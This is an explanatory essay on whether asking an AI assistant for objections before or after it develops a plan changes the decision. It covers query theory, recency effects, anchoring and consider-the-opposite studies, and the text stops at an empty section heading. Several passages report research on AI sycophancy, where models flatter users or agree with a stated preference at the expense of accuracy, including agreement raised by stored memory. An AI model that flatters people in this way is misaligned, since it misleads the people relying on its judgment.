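# Asking an AI assistant for objections before or after it develops an idea

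## Two ways to order the work with an AI assistant

People now bring decisions about jobs, money, health and relationships to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text they receive. Someone weighing an idea can ask an assistant for a list of objections or for a plan with steps, costs and dates. Anyone who wants both has to choose which to ask for first. Asking for objections before asking the assistant to develop the idea is called critique first, and the reverse order is called elaboration first. The question is whether the order changes how well people decide, and if so, how.

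Suppose a physiotherapist who runs one busy clinic is deciding whether to open a second in the next town. A suitable unit is available, and the landlord wants an answer within the month. She can ask an AI assistant for objections either before or after it develops the idea.

| Workflow | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Critique first | "I run a physiotherapy clinic and am deciding whether to open a second one in the next town. What are the strongest reasons against opening it?" | "Write a plan for opening it, covering premises, staff, costs and the first year." |
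| Elaboration first | "I run a physiotherapy clinic and am deciding whether to open a second one in the next town. Write a plan for opening it, covering premises, staff, costs and the first year." | "What are the strongest reasons against opening it?" |

The requests are identical in both rows, but their order changes what the assistant writes. Under critique first, it objects to a bare idea (the town may have too few patients, she cannot be in two places at once) and can answer those objections in the plan that follows. Under elaboration first, it can object to details, such as a budget that assumes a full appointment book by the third month, but the plan stays the same unless she asks for a revision. Since elaboration first ends with objections rather than a plan that may already allow for them, a fair comparison has to add a revised plan to it or else measure only whether she signs the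 lease.

### The advice on each side

Putting critique first is often called "failure-first" or "inversion" prompting. PCWorld's *This prompt trick forces AI to stop flattering you and think harder* (April 2026) recommends it as a remedy for chatbots that praise half-formed ideas. The user tells the model to consider possible points of failure before it offers a solution. One version, from a Reddit forum on prompts, has the model list what would break fastest and where the logic is weakest, and only then give a corrected answer. A longer version asks for three to five specific ways the solution could fail, followed by a final solution with safeguards against them. In TechRadar's *I use the 'invert' prompt to answer problems before they arise*, the user adds only one line to the end of a request, asking ChatGPT how they could fail and then for advice that turns those failures around. The method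 resembles the premortem, an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why.

The opposite advice comes from "steelmanning", the practice of putting a position in its strongest form before attacking it. In *The Contrarian Agent*, Shanahan sets up two agents, programs that each run a language model on a fixed task. One strengthens the proposal, and the other looks for fatal flaws in the strengthened version. If the critic finds one, Shanahan's rule is to abandon the idea. Forward Future, a site about AI, suggests a simpler pair of prompts, one asking for the case for an idea and the next for the case against it. The LessWrong post *Steelman Solitaire* describes a similar method for one person, in which the writer argues alone in a note-taking program, alternating between the best argument, the best counter-argument and the best reply to that.

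These recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because they serve different purposes. Failure-first prompting mostly assumes that the user will go ahead and aims to make the plan sturdier. Shanahan's sequence tests whether to go ahead at all. The physiotherapist has to make that decision before a sturdier plan is of any use to her, and either order could mislead her. Objections to a vague idea may lead her to drop something that an hour's development would have rescued, while a detailed plan may make a poor idea look settled. PCWorld and TechRadar base their advice on their writers' own experience, and neither tried the opposite order for comparison.

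### The person and the context

The order can affect the physiotherapist's own thinking. The reasons she thinks of first may affect which ones she thinks of later, a first answer may anchor her later judgments by pulling them towards it, and an evening spent on a plan may leave her attached to it. All of this could also happen with a human adviser or with no adviser.

The order can also affect the model through the context, which is the text of the conversation that the model reads before each reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. OpenAI's documentation for developers describes each request as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing between replies and the surrounding software supplies the earlier messages again each time. So when the physiotherapist asks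 for objections under elaboration first, the model receives her opening message, the whole plan and her new question, and the objections depend on all of them. Under critique first, the model writes the plan with the objections already in its context. With recent Claude models, Anthropic's programming interface also keeps, by default, the reasoning that the model wrote out before its earlier replies, so the context includes the reasoning behind the plan even though she cannot see it on the page.

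A researcher can study these two routes separately. In one design, the physiotherapist reads the plan and then asks for objections to the bare idea in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains none of the earlier exchange. The model then works from the same text as it would if she had asked for the critique first, so any remaining effect of order must come from her. The researcher can also prepare one plan and one list of objections in advance and give them to different people in different orders, which removes the model's context as a factor. The how-to page *Stress-Test Any Plan with a Fresh AI Chat* recommends finishing the plan, then pasting it into a new chat and asking for a critique. The model still reads the plan, but not the conversation that produced it.

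However, a new chat does not always start with a fresh context. Claude's memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next, is on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Even a "temporary" chat in ChatGPT can draw on stored memories unless the user picks the "Unpersonalized" setting before the first message, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains. If the physiotherapist works on her plan on Monday evening, a new chat on Tuesday may draw on details from that conversation. This could affect the critique, because stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user, according to researchers at Penn State and MIT who observed 38 people using a chatbot in daily life over two weeks.

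### Four variables that are easy to confuse

Advice about when to ask for objections tends to change more than the timing. The two options it compares can easily also differ in whether any critique happens, who produces it, and whether the person already holds a view.

Much of the enthusiasm for failure-first prompts comes from comparing them with prompts that ask for no criticism at all. TechRadar's writer asked ChatGPT to plan a family Saturday. Given an ordinary request, it produced a clean schedule. Given a failure-first prompt, it warned about packing in too much, forgetting travel time and choosing things that only one person would enjoy, and then produced a looser outline. The second plan may well be better, but asking for the schedule first and the warnings second might have worked as well. *Steelman Solitaire* has a similar gap, since it compares its method with "free-style" thinking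 and not with the same arguments in another order.

PCWorld's three sample prompts differ in when they ask for objections. Two ask for the flaws before the answer. The third, from a support team at the University of Iowa, asks for the strongest counterargument to an existing recommendation, so elaboration comes first even though the prompt is labeled failure-first. Sample requests in West Virginia University's guidance page *Providing Additional Instruction* also ask for weaknesses in an approach the user already has. Asking for both parts in a single prompt also differs from asking in two turns. In a single reply, the model writes the objections before the plan, but the person receives everything at once and can skip to the end. With two prompts, she reads one reply and has time to react before she asks for the next. An experiment that uses a single prompt therefore mainly tests how the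 order affects the model.

The physiotherapist also has to choose where the objections come from. She could write her own, ask a colleague, ask the assistant that wrote the plan, or follow Shanahan and use a separate critic. Thinking of a reason takes effort and draws on her own memory, while reading ten reasons that a model produced in a few seconds does neither, and she may find the model's reasons easier to dismiss or easier to accept without checking. A result from people who generated their own objections may therefore not apply to people who read an AI's.

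Whether the person already holds a view affects the model as well as the person, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) matching content phrased as either a question or a statement, and had other language models score the replies for sycophancy. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe". Rewording the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

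Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, ran a larger test with a simpler measure. It covered 106 models and 20 choices between two defensible options, from names for a cat to job offers, and limited the models to answering yes or no. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was the better one, the share of yes answers rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. (Dubois and colleagues' matching figure is a grader's score, not a share of answers.) Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model's tendency to favor one of them cannot explain the result. Showing the preference by ending the question with a confident "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with a neutral question, while a hesitant "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?" did. These results concern one-word answers to a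 single message, so they leave open whether a model also gives weaker objections when a user who sounds committed asks for them outright.

The clinic prompts use "am deciding whether" for this reason. A published template for the same job, Reboot Foundation's *Devils Advocate Prompt* (2026), has the user begin with "I'm planning to", which implies that the choice is more or less made. The wording can also drift when elaboration comes first. After an hour with an attractive plan, the physiotherapist may well type "I'm going ahead with this, any problems?" instead of the neutral question in the table. If the objections are then mild, her phrasing could be the cause, although the order of work may have led her to phrase it that way. An experimenter can fix the wording in advance, but the measured effect of order then excludes any part that comes through phrasing.

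### What would count as a better decision

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure where a right answer exists, as with a sum, a diagnosis or a forecast whose date has passed. The physiotherapist's decision whether to sign the clinic lease can't be checked as a whole, because the physiotherapist never sees how the other choice would have gone. But parts of it can be, such as how many patients the new site will see in its first year.

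Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If she makes ten predictions about the business and puts each at 80%, about eight should come true. Criticism can improve her calibration without changing any decisions, for instance by lowering her confidence from 95% to a level her record supports. It can also push her confidence too low.

The remaining decision outcomes, bad ideas dropped and good ideas kept, are hard to interpret separately. A prompt that asks for the strongest reasons against an idea will return reasons against a good idea too, so a workflow may only make people more reluctant. Suppose 100 clinic owners are each considering a second site, and 50 of the sites would prosper while 50 would lose money. With one workflow, the owners drop 30 of the bad ideas and 10 of the good ones. With the other, they drop 40 of the bad and 20 of the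 good. The owners make 70 right decisions out of 100 either way. The second workflow prevents more failures, but only by making the owners more cautious, not better at telling a good site from a bad one. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much a failed clinic costs compared with a missed opportunity.

Experts usually rate the quality of the final plan, preferably without knowing which workflow produced it. These ratings suit the purpose of failure-first prompting well, but they are a weaker guide to whether the idea was worth pursuing. For example, a plan for a new clinic can deal sensibly with every listed risk even if the town does not need the clinic.

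The most informative evidence for any of these outcomes is a randomised comparison, which assigns people to workflows by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in the workflow and its effects. To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). An effect size of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation. An effect size applies only to the outcome that the researchers measured. For example, a workflow could have a large effect on how many objections people write down and no effect on whether they sign the lease.

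## How the reasons listed first crowd out the later ones

Suppose the physiotherapist works without the assistant and lists every reason she can think of for opening the second clinic, then every reason against. Query theory predicts that she would write different lists if she started with the reasons against, even though she would know the same things about the town, her staff and her savings. According to this theory, people build their preferences from reasons they retrieve from memory one side at a time, and they retrieve the first side more fully. Whichever side she starts with will tend to have the longer list, and her decision will lean towards it.

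### From one question to two lists

"Should I open a second clinic?" is too broad to look up in memory, so people split it, usually without noticing, into narrower questions such as "Why open it?" and "Why stay with one clinic?" The theory is named after these narrower questions, or queries.

People run the queries one after the other, and the situation often determines which comes first. Weber and Johnson (2011), in *Query theory*, point to defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing. Some countries treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object, while others require people to sign up. Weber and Johnson argue that this difference affects whether people think first of reasons for donating or reasons against it. The first query can also be about an option that someone already wants.

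The order matters because of output interference, the tendency of items recalled first to make later items harder to recall. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea to experiments in which people memorise a list and then recall part of it. Recalling some items temporarily suppresses the rest, and the recalled items keep coming back to mind when people search for others. So the physiotherapist may write six reasons for opening the clinic, turn to the other column, and find herself thinking about the good parking again. She stops after three objections, although she might have found six if she had listed objections first.

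She then chooses based on the balance of reasons she has recalled. With six in favor and three against, opening the clinic looks like the better option. The missing objections were only harder to recall while she was deciding, and she may remember one of them in the car a week later.

### A gift certificate now or later

Weber and colleagues tested the theory on a known asymmetry in how people treat delays. People who expect to receive something today demand much more to wait for it than people who expect it later will give up to have it today. The options can be the same in both cases, a smaller amount now or a larger amount later, but people seem less patient when deciding whether to wait.

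The researchers measured patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one dollar due in a year. A person with a factor of 1 doesn't mind waiting at all, and a lower factor means more impatience. To calculate it, they found the amount today (x₁) that each person considered as good as a larger amount in three months (x₂). Three months is a quarter of a year, so they raised the ratio of the two amounts to the fourth power:

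discount factor = (x₁ / x₂)⁴

Someone who values $50 today the same as $62.50 in three months has a ratio of 0.8 and a discount factor of about 0.41.

In the first experiment, 176 volunteers considered an Amazon gift certificate that one of them would actually receive. Half were told they might get a $50 certificate that day and could wait three months for a larger one (the delay condition). The other half were told they might get a $75 certificate in three months and could take a smaller one that day (the acceleration condition). They typed out their thoughts, then made a series of choices that revealed their discount factors, which averaged .34 in the delay condition and .57 in the acceleration condition. In the delay condition, reasons for taking the certificate now also came to mind earlier and made up 39% of people's thoughts, compared with 28% in the acceleration condition.

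That pattern fits query theory, but it would also appear if people decided first and then typed a justification. The second experiment therefore controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. Another 112 people listed reasons for taking the smaller certificate that day and reasons for taking the larger one later, as two separate tasks. Half started with the option they had been told to expect, which the first experiment suggested was the natural order. The other half did the tasks in reverse. The last column of the table converts each discount factor back into dollars with the formula above.

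| Order of listing | Condition | Discount factor | Value today of $100 due in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Delay | .28 | $72.74 |
| Natural | Acceleration | .63 | $89.09 |
| Reversed | Delay | .41 | $80.02 |
| Reversed | Acceleration | .48 | $83.24 |

In the natural order, people in the two conditions differed by about $16 in how much they valued the same future $100. In the reversed order the gap was about $3, and the difference in discount factors was no longer statistically significant. People listed about five thoughts on average in either order, but they listed more reasons for taking the certificate now when they were asked for those first.

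Reversing the order closed the gap. If only the written lists mattered, it should also have made people in the delay condition the more patient group, but it did not. Weber and colleagues suggest that people had already run the queries silently in the natural order, and that the written task worked against this. A weakness of their analysis is that they tested the gap separately within each order and did not report a direct test of whether the two gaps differed.

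Later work makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, repeated the manipulation with losses as well as gains, and listing reasons in the unnatural order again removed the difference between delaying and accelerating. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combined results on framing effects, which are changes in people's choices caused by how the same options are presented. Changing the order of the reasons cut the average framing effect from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39, each based on about 1,700 people. The remaining effect is still sizeable, which fits the idea that a written list only partly overrides the thinking a person has already done.

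It is less certain that output interference is the cause. In a third experiment, Weber and colleagues had 89 people make the gift-certificate choice, then gave about half of them a quick sorting task. They saw short statements on a screen and pressed a key to indicate whether each came from a decision like the one they had just made. Those in the delay condition were quicker than the others to recognise reasons for taking the certificate now, and those in the acceleration condition were quicker to recognise reasons for waiting. This suggests that each group found the reasons on one side easier to recall. But people sorted the statements after choosing, and the choice itself may have brought the supporting reasons to mind. The researchers also note that difficulty in switching between tasks could produce the same interference.

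The question the physiotherapist first asks herself matters as much as the first one she writes down. She has one clinic now, so she may begin with reasons to keep it that way. Or she may already be keen on the idea, in which case she probably begins with its attractions, and writing the objections first counteracts that order. If she is cautious by habit, writing the objections first repeats the order of her thoughts, and it would help more to write the reasons in favor first.

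### Forecasts, and a choice among three options

How long someone will wait for a gift certificate is a matter of taste, so neither .28 nor .63 is the right answer. Forecasts are closer to the physiotherapist's problem, because she needs to judge whether the new clinic will find enough patients. Hoch (1984) asked people for reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not. According to the summary in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006), the side they thought about first had more influence on their judgments.

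Moser found the same in an experiment with 58 investors, who considered arguments for and against a company reaching a given level of earnings. The order of the arguments affected how many reasons the investors could produce on each side, and they judged the outcome with more reasons to be more probable, although the company's real prospects were the same whichever side came first. Moser attributes this to output interference combined with availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how many reasons come to mind or how easily they come.

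Some of the investors also had the company's financial statements, which may have reduced the effect slightly but did not eliminate it. Moser's result therefore gives the physiotherapist little reason to rely on a careful budget to protect her from the order of her own thoughts. It also shows how order can damage calibration, because when two groups have the same information and reach different average probabilities, at least one average must be wrong.

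The theory also extends to choices with more than two options. Poon, Luckman and colleagues (2023), in *A query theory account of the attraction effect*, studied what happens when a third option is clearly worse than one of the other two. Suppose the physiotherapist is comparing a cheap unit with little parking and an expensive unit with plenty. The agent then shows her a third, which costs slightly more than the cheap unit and has even less parking. She has no reason to take it, but seeing it makes the cheap unit look better. This is the attraction effect. The cheap unit is called the target and the expensive one the competitor. In the first experiment, 261 participants gave more reasons for the target than for the competitor, and gave them earlier. In the second, with 703 participants, the researchers set the order in which people gave their reasons, and the size of the effect depended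 on that order.

Ting and Wallsten (2011) applied query theory to sunk costs, the money and effort that someone has already put into a course of action. The range of these studies matters more here than any one of them, because query theory began as an account of why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If it worked only for goods such as mugs and gift certificates, it would have little bearing on a decision about a clinic lease.

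### When the latest evidence weighs more

In all of these experiments people had to come up with the reasons themselves. Evidence often arrives from outside, one piece at a time, and then the advantage can pass to whatever comes last. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a belief-adjustment model for this situation. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that moves with each new piece of evidence. In the version that *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out, each piece has a strength, and the size of the move also depends on where the belief already stands:

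- after a reason in favor, new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)
- after a reason against, new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

Suppose the physiotherapist starts at 0.5, undecided about whether the clinic would succeed, and reads one reason on each side, both with a strength of 0.4. The reason in favor closes 40% of the gap between her belief and 1, while the reason against reduces her belief by 40%. If she reads the reason in favor first, her belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If she reads the reason against first, her belief falls to 0.3 and then rises by 40% of the remaining 0.7, to 0.58. In both cases, she ends up leaning towards the reason she read last.

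The cause is a contrast effect. According to Ibrahim and Shehata in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the more strongly someone believes something, the more bad news lowers the belief and the less good news raises it. An objection therefore lowers belief more when it follows a reason in favor. A person who combined independent pieces of evidence by the rules of probability would reach the same belief in either order.

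The order of two opposing reasons matters more when the reasons are stronger. Let a be the strength of the reason in favor, b the strength of the reason against, and C the starting belief. Reading the reason in favor first gives a final belief of (1 − a)(1 − b)C + a(1 − b). Reading it last gives (1 − a)(1 − b)C + a. The difference is a × b, whatever the starting belief. If both reasons have strength 0.4, the difference is 0.16, so a starting belief of 0.5 ends at either 0.42 or 0.58. If both have strength 0.1, the difference is only 0.01.

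Long lists make the effect of order larger, however. Ten reasons in favor with a strength of 0.1 each, read one after another, together close about 65% of the gap between the reader's starting belief and 1. If the physiotherapist starts at 0.5 and reads ten such reasons in favor and then ten against, her final belief in the model is about 0.29. If she reads the objections first, it is about 0.71. An assistant can write twenty short reasons in a few seconds, so this is a realistic amount of reading. The calculation assumes that she changes her mind a little after every item and that each item tells her something new. Lists from an assistant often repeat a point in different words, and a careful reader would discount the repeats.

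Experiments have found this recency effect, in which the latest evidence gets extra weight, in the conditions where the model predicts it. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) asked 40 students to act as a ship's captain judging whether an approaching plane was friendly. In the key test, one clue suggested that the plane was hostile (it was off the commercial air routes) and the other suggested that it was friendly (it identified itself by radio as a commercial plane). The students rated the plane as friendlier when the friendly clue came last, even after 50 practice rounds in which they learned whether each answer was correct.

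Practice and instruction seem to offer limited protection against order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also reported recency among people who had been trained on the task. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, as the product of a and b would predict.

How often people stop to judge affects how much the order of evidence matters. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025), 159 people read a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimate averaged 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defense's did, and their verdicts shifted too. The other group gave an estimate only after each complete set of four, and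 for them the order made no significant difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the last set as a whole. The order again made no significant difference, with average estimates of 61% and 55%.

Recency therefore appeared only when people worked through the final set one piece at a time. This contradicts part of Hogarth and Einhorn's account, which predicts recency in complex tasks even when people wait until the end to judge. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who read a whole set build a single story from it, and that the story depends less on who spoke last. They also say their task may not have been demanding enough to make people rely on the latest evidence.

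### When an assistant supplies the reasons

When an assistant lists the reasons, the person mostly reads them instead of recalling them, so different findings apply. Weber and Johnson state that a person's memory suppresses competing arguments only when that person generates the arguments, not when somebody else does. They proposed this as a theory about conversations between people, without an experiment, but the same reasoning implies that reading a machine's list does not cause the suppression that usually makes a second list thin.

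The two workflows then have different predicted effects, depending on how the physiotherapist gets her reasons. The table is based on the assumption that developing the idea mainly gives her reasons in favor of it.

| How she gets the reasons | Critique first tips her towards | Elaboration first tips her towards |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks of them herself | Dropping the idea | Pursuing it |
| She reads them one at a time and reconsiders after each | Pursuing it | Dropping it |
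| She reads each reply as a whole and then reconsiders | Neither | Neither |

The bottom row probably describes most chatbot use. Each reply arrives all at once, so the user reads the plan and forms a view, then asks for objections and forms another. This resembles the condition in which Qiao and Lagnado found no effect of order. If she instead asks the assistant to expand on the objections one by one, and considers after each whether to go on, her situation is closer to the middle row.

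The assistant also weakens the link Moser found between order and the number of reasons. The physiotherapist can ask for five reasons on each side, and the second five will come as easily as the first. She may judge the clinic's chances by how many reasons she has and how easily they came, but neither now depends on which side she asked for first. This is a reason to ask for the same number on each side, whichever comes first.

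But the claim that reading favors the last side, or neither side, is open to doubt. Few tests have varied the order in which people read AI-written reasons. The closest evidence concerns AI safety via debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is a primacy effect, an advantage for whatever comes first. Output interference is an unlikely cause because the judges did not have to come up with the arguments.

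Readers may also favor early items for other reasons. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) review several, including anchoring on an early impression. They also describe an older distinction, in which judgments people form as information comes in tend to favor the early items, while judgments they make later from memory tend to favor the recent ones. This is hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model, in which judging along the way favors the last items, so the middle row of the table is the least certain. A physiotherapist who has settled on a view by the end of the plan may try to explain the objections away, and the plan then keeps its advantage even though she recalled nothing.

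Reading the assistant's objections may also make it harder for her to remember her own. In experiments on part-set cuing, people who see some items from a list they have learned can find it harder to recall the rest. If the assistant lists sensible objections about competition, rent and staffing, she may be less likely to remember that the landlord was evasive about the heating when she viewed the unit. The assistant can't know about the heating unless she mentions it. She can guard against forgetting such objections by writing down her own before she reads any, although output interference can still make the later ones harder to recall as she writes.

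A plan also differs from a list of reasons in favor because it describes opening the clinic as something that is going to happen, with a date for the first appointment. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Koriat and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which people who imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Ford victory more likely than people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning. A plan might therefore raise her confidence without giving her any explicit reason, and the experiments on listing reasons would not measure that effect.

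A direct test would use one AI-written set of reasons for an idea and one set against. Preparing both in advance would keep out the order effects of language models themselves, such as the preference for earlier items that *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found in Gemma 4. Half the participants would read the two sets and half would write their own, with the order varied in both groups. If the advantage of going first disappeared among the readers, output interference would be the likely explanation. If it remained, the cause would have to be something that reading and recalling share, such as an early impression that people then fail to revise.

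## Anchoring on a first answer and arguing against it

Before the physiotherapist asks for a plan, she may have no idea how many appointments a week a second clinic would fill. Once she reads a figure in the plan, say 60 by the sixth month, her own estimate will probably be closer to 60 than it would have been otherwise. This is anchoring, the pull of a first number, answer or draft on later judgments. A well-known remedy is to consider the opposite by listing reasons one's current answer may be wrong. That requires already having an answer, which seems to favor asking for the plan first.

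### Why a first number sticks

In a classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People whose number was 10% guessed 25% on average, and people whose number was 65% guessed 45%. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reviews several failed attempts to prevent this. Neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the bias and its direction reduced the effect. Expertise gave little protection either. Experienced estate agents could inspect a house and read all the usual information about it, yet their valuations differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value, depending on the listing price they had seen.

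Later research has also supported anchoring. A 2014 replication project reproduced the effects that Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) reported in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations. The average remained large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

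Mussweiler and Strack's selective accessibility model explains anchoring through memory. Suppose someone asks people whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to the model, they test whether the price could be 40,000 by looking for facts that fit, such as that a Mercedes costs even more. They then recall those facts most easily when they make their own estimate, so it ends up near 40,000. Similarly, checking whether 60 appointments is plausible may remind the physiotherapist of her waiting list and the new housing estate, but not of the rival practice by the station. Listing reasons against the figure is meant to remind her of the rival practice.

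### Arguing against the number

Mussweiler and colleagues tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the job. An experimenter arrived with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks (the low anchor) or 5,000 marks (the high anchor), and asked whether that was too high or too low. With half the experts, he added that a friend disagreed with the price and asked for arguments against it. Then he asked every expert for an estimate.

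Experts who listed no arguments valued the car on average at 2,520 marks after the low anchor and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Those who argued against the anchor gave average values of 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347. The friend's opinion may have caused some of this narrowing, because it gave the experts a second view of the price as well as a reason to think of arguments. In the high-anchor group, experts who produced more arguments tended to give lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments mattered too, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

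A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate estimate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Arguing against the high anchor lowered the average estimate from within that range to below it.

The second study varied the direction of the arguments independently of the anchor. Thirty-one students estimated the probability that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine, an opposition leader, would be nominated as a candidate. They first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, numbers that the researchers described as random. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. Estimates averaged about half a standard deviation above the mean after arguments in favor and about half a standard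 deviation below it after arguments against. The anchors still affected the estimates, and the arguments did not significantly change the size of that effect, although a study of 31 people could easily miss such a change.

So a list of arguments seems to push an estimate in the direction they support, whatever the anchor was. That corrects the estimate only if the anchor pulled it the other way. If the assistant's 60 appointments were too cautious, asking for objections to the plan would push the physiotherapist's estimate further from the truth. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people can distort an accurate judgment by correcting for an influence that was never there. Since the physiotherapist cannot know which way the figure is wrong, she could ask why 60 might be too high and, in a separate prompt, why it might be too low.

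### From estimates to confidence

People can hold on to a first answer even when it isn't a number. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. In earlier studies, people had been too confident on such questions. When they gave a probability of 90%, they were right only about 75% of the time.

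To find out which kind of reason helps, the researchers had 200 volunteers answer 30 questions normally and then 30 more. For the second 30, after choosing an answer but before giving a probability, one group wrote the best reason for their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote both. Only the group that wrote just the reason against became significantly better calibrated. Writing a reason in favor made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons.

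People found it hard to produce even one objection. The researchers excluded 11 people from the second group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, though the group's improvement remained significant with them included. Surprisingly, the third group did not improve. Its objections were seldom independent points, and some merely qualified the supporting reason or cast doubt on it. The researchers suggest that writing one supporting reason may have been enough to set the direction of people's thinking. An assistant asked for "pros and cons" could likewise list cons that mostly respond to the pros, so asking for objections separately is probably safer.

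Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) applied the idea to beliefs. They had supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluate research on it, and in another experiment had people test an impression of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgments more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who already believe they are being fair may not know what to change when told to be fair, whereas "suppose this study had found the reverse" gives them something specific to do.

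### How much it helps, and for how long

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger test, an online survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. Participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance out of 100. They saw a high or low anchor for each task, and some had to give two reasons why it was too high or too low before they answered. The table compares the results with those from the car study.

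| Judgment | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after listing reasons against the anchor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 20.0 | 13.8 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

Two reasons were enough to reduce anchoring, but much of it remained. The change ranged from 0.23 standard deviations for the low performance anchor to 0.76 for the high one. In a later analysis by job, managers who saw the high anchor for emails did not change their answers significantly, while other employees did. The scenarios were short and fictional, and the researchers expect that both anchoring and the remedy could be weaker in real decisions.

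Other studies suggest a partial and uneven effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), considering the opposite after a high anchor lowered people's ratings of a supplier's costs by about a third of a standard deviation, but did not significantly change their ratings of its service. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that debiasing reduced anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also linked debiasing to smaller effects. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, a systematic review, counted 60 of 87 studies as at least partly successful, though these covered many techniques and biases.

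There is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts, because people in these experiments gave their estimates soon after listing their reasons. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, retested 154 people four weeks after training, but the training had people compare examples of biases rather than consider the opposite. Until someone runs a similar test of considering the opposite, it is safest to assume that it helps only with the estimate at hand. If the physiotherapist rereads the plan a week later, she may need to consider the opposite again.

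Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring works. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, supported the selective accessibility model. They found no anchoring when the comparison brought to mind the same information people would have used for their estimate anyway. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, found no evidence for the model in any of five experiments. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* also contradicts the model. The metastudy's results fit better with an older account, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon.

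On that account, objections may work by giving people a reason to keep adjusting away from their first answer. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two more possibilities. People may average their first answer with the opposite one, or considering objections may make them less certain, so they choose an answer nearer the middle of the scale.

Why the remedy works matters when an AI writes the objections. If it works by reminding people of relevant facts, good objections should help more than poor ones. If people just compromise between their first answer and the objection, an objection that is false for the physiotherapist's town could move her estimate almost as far as a true one. It would help her to check each objection before changing her estimate.

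### When a long list backfires

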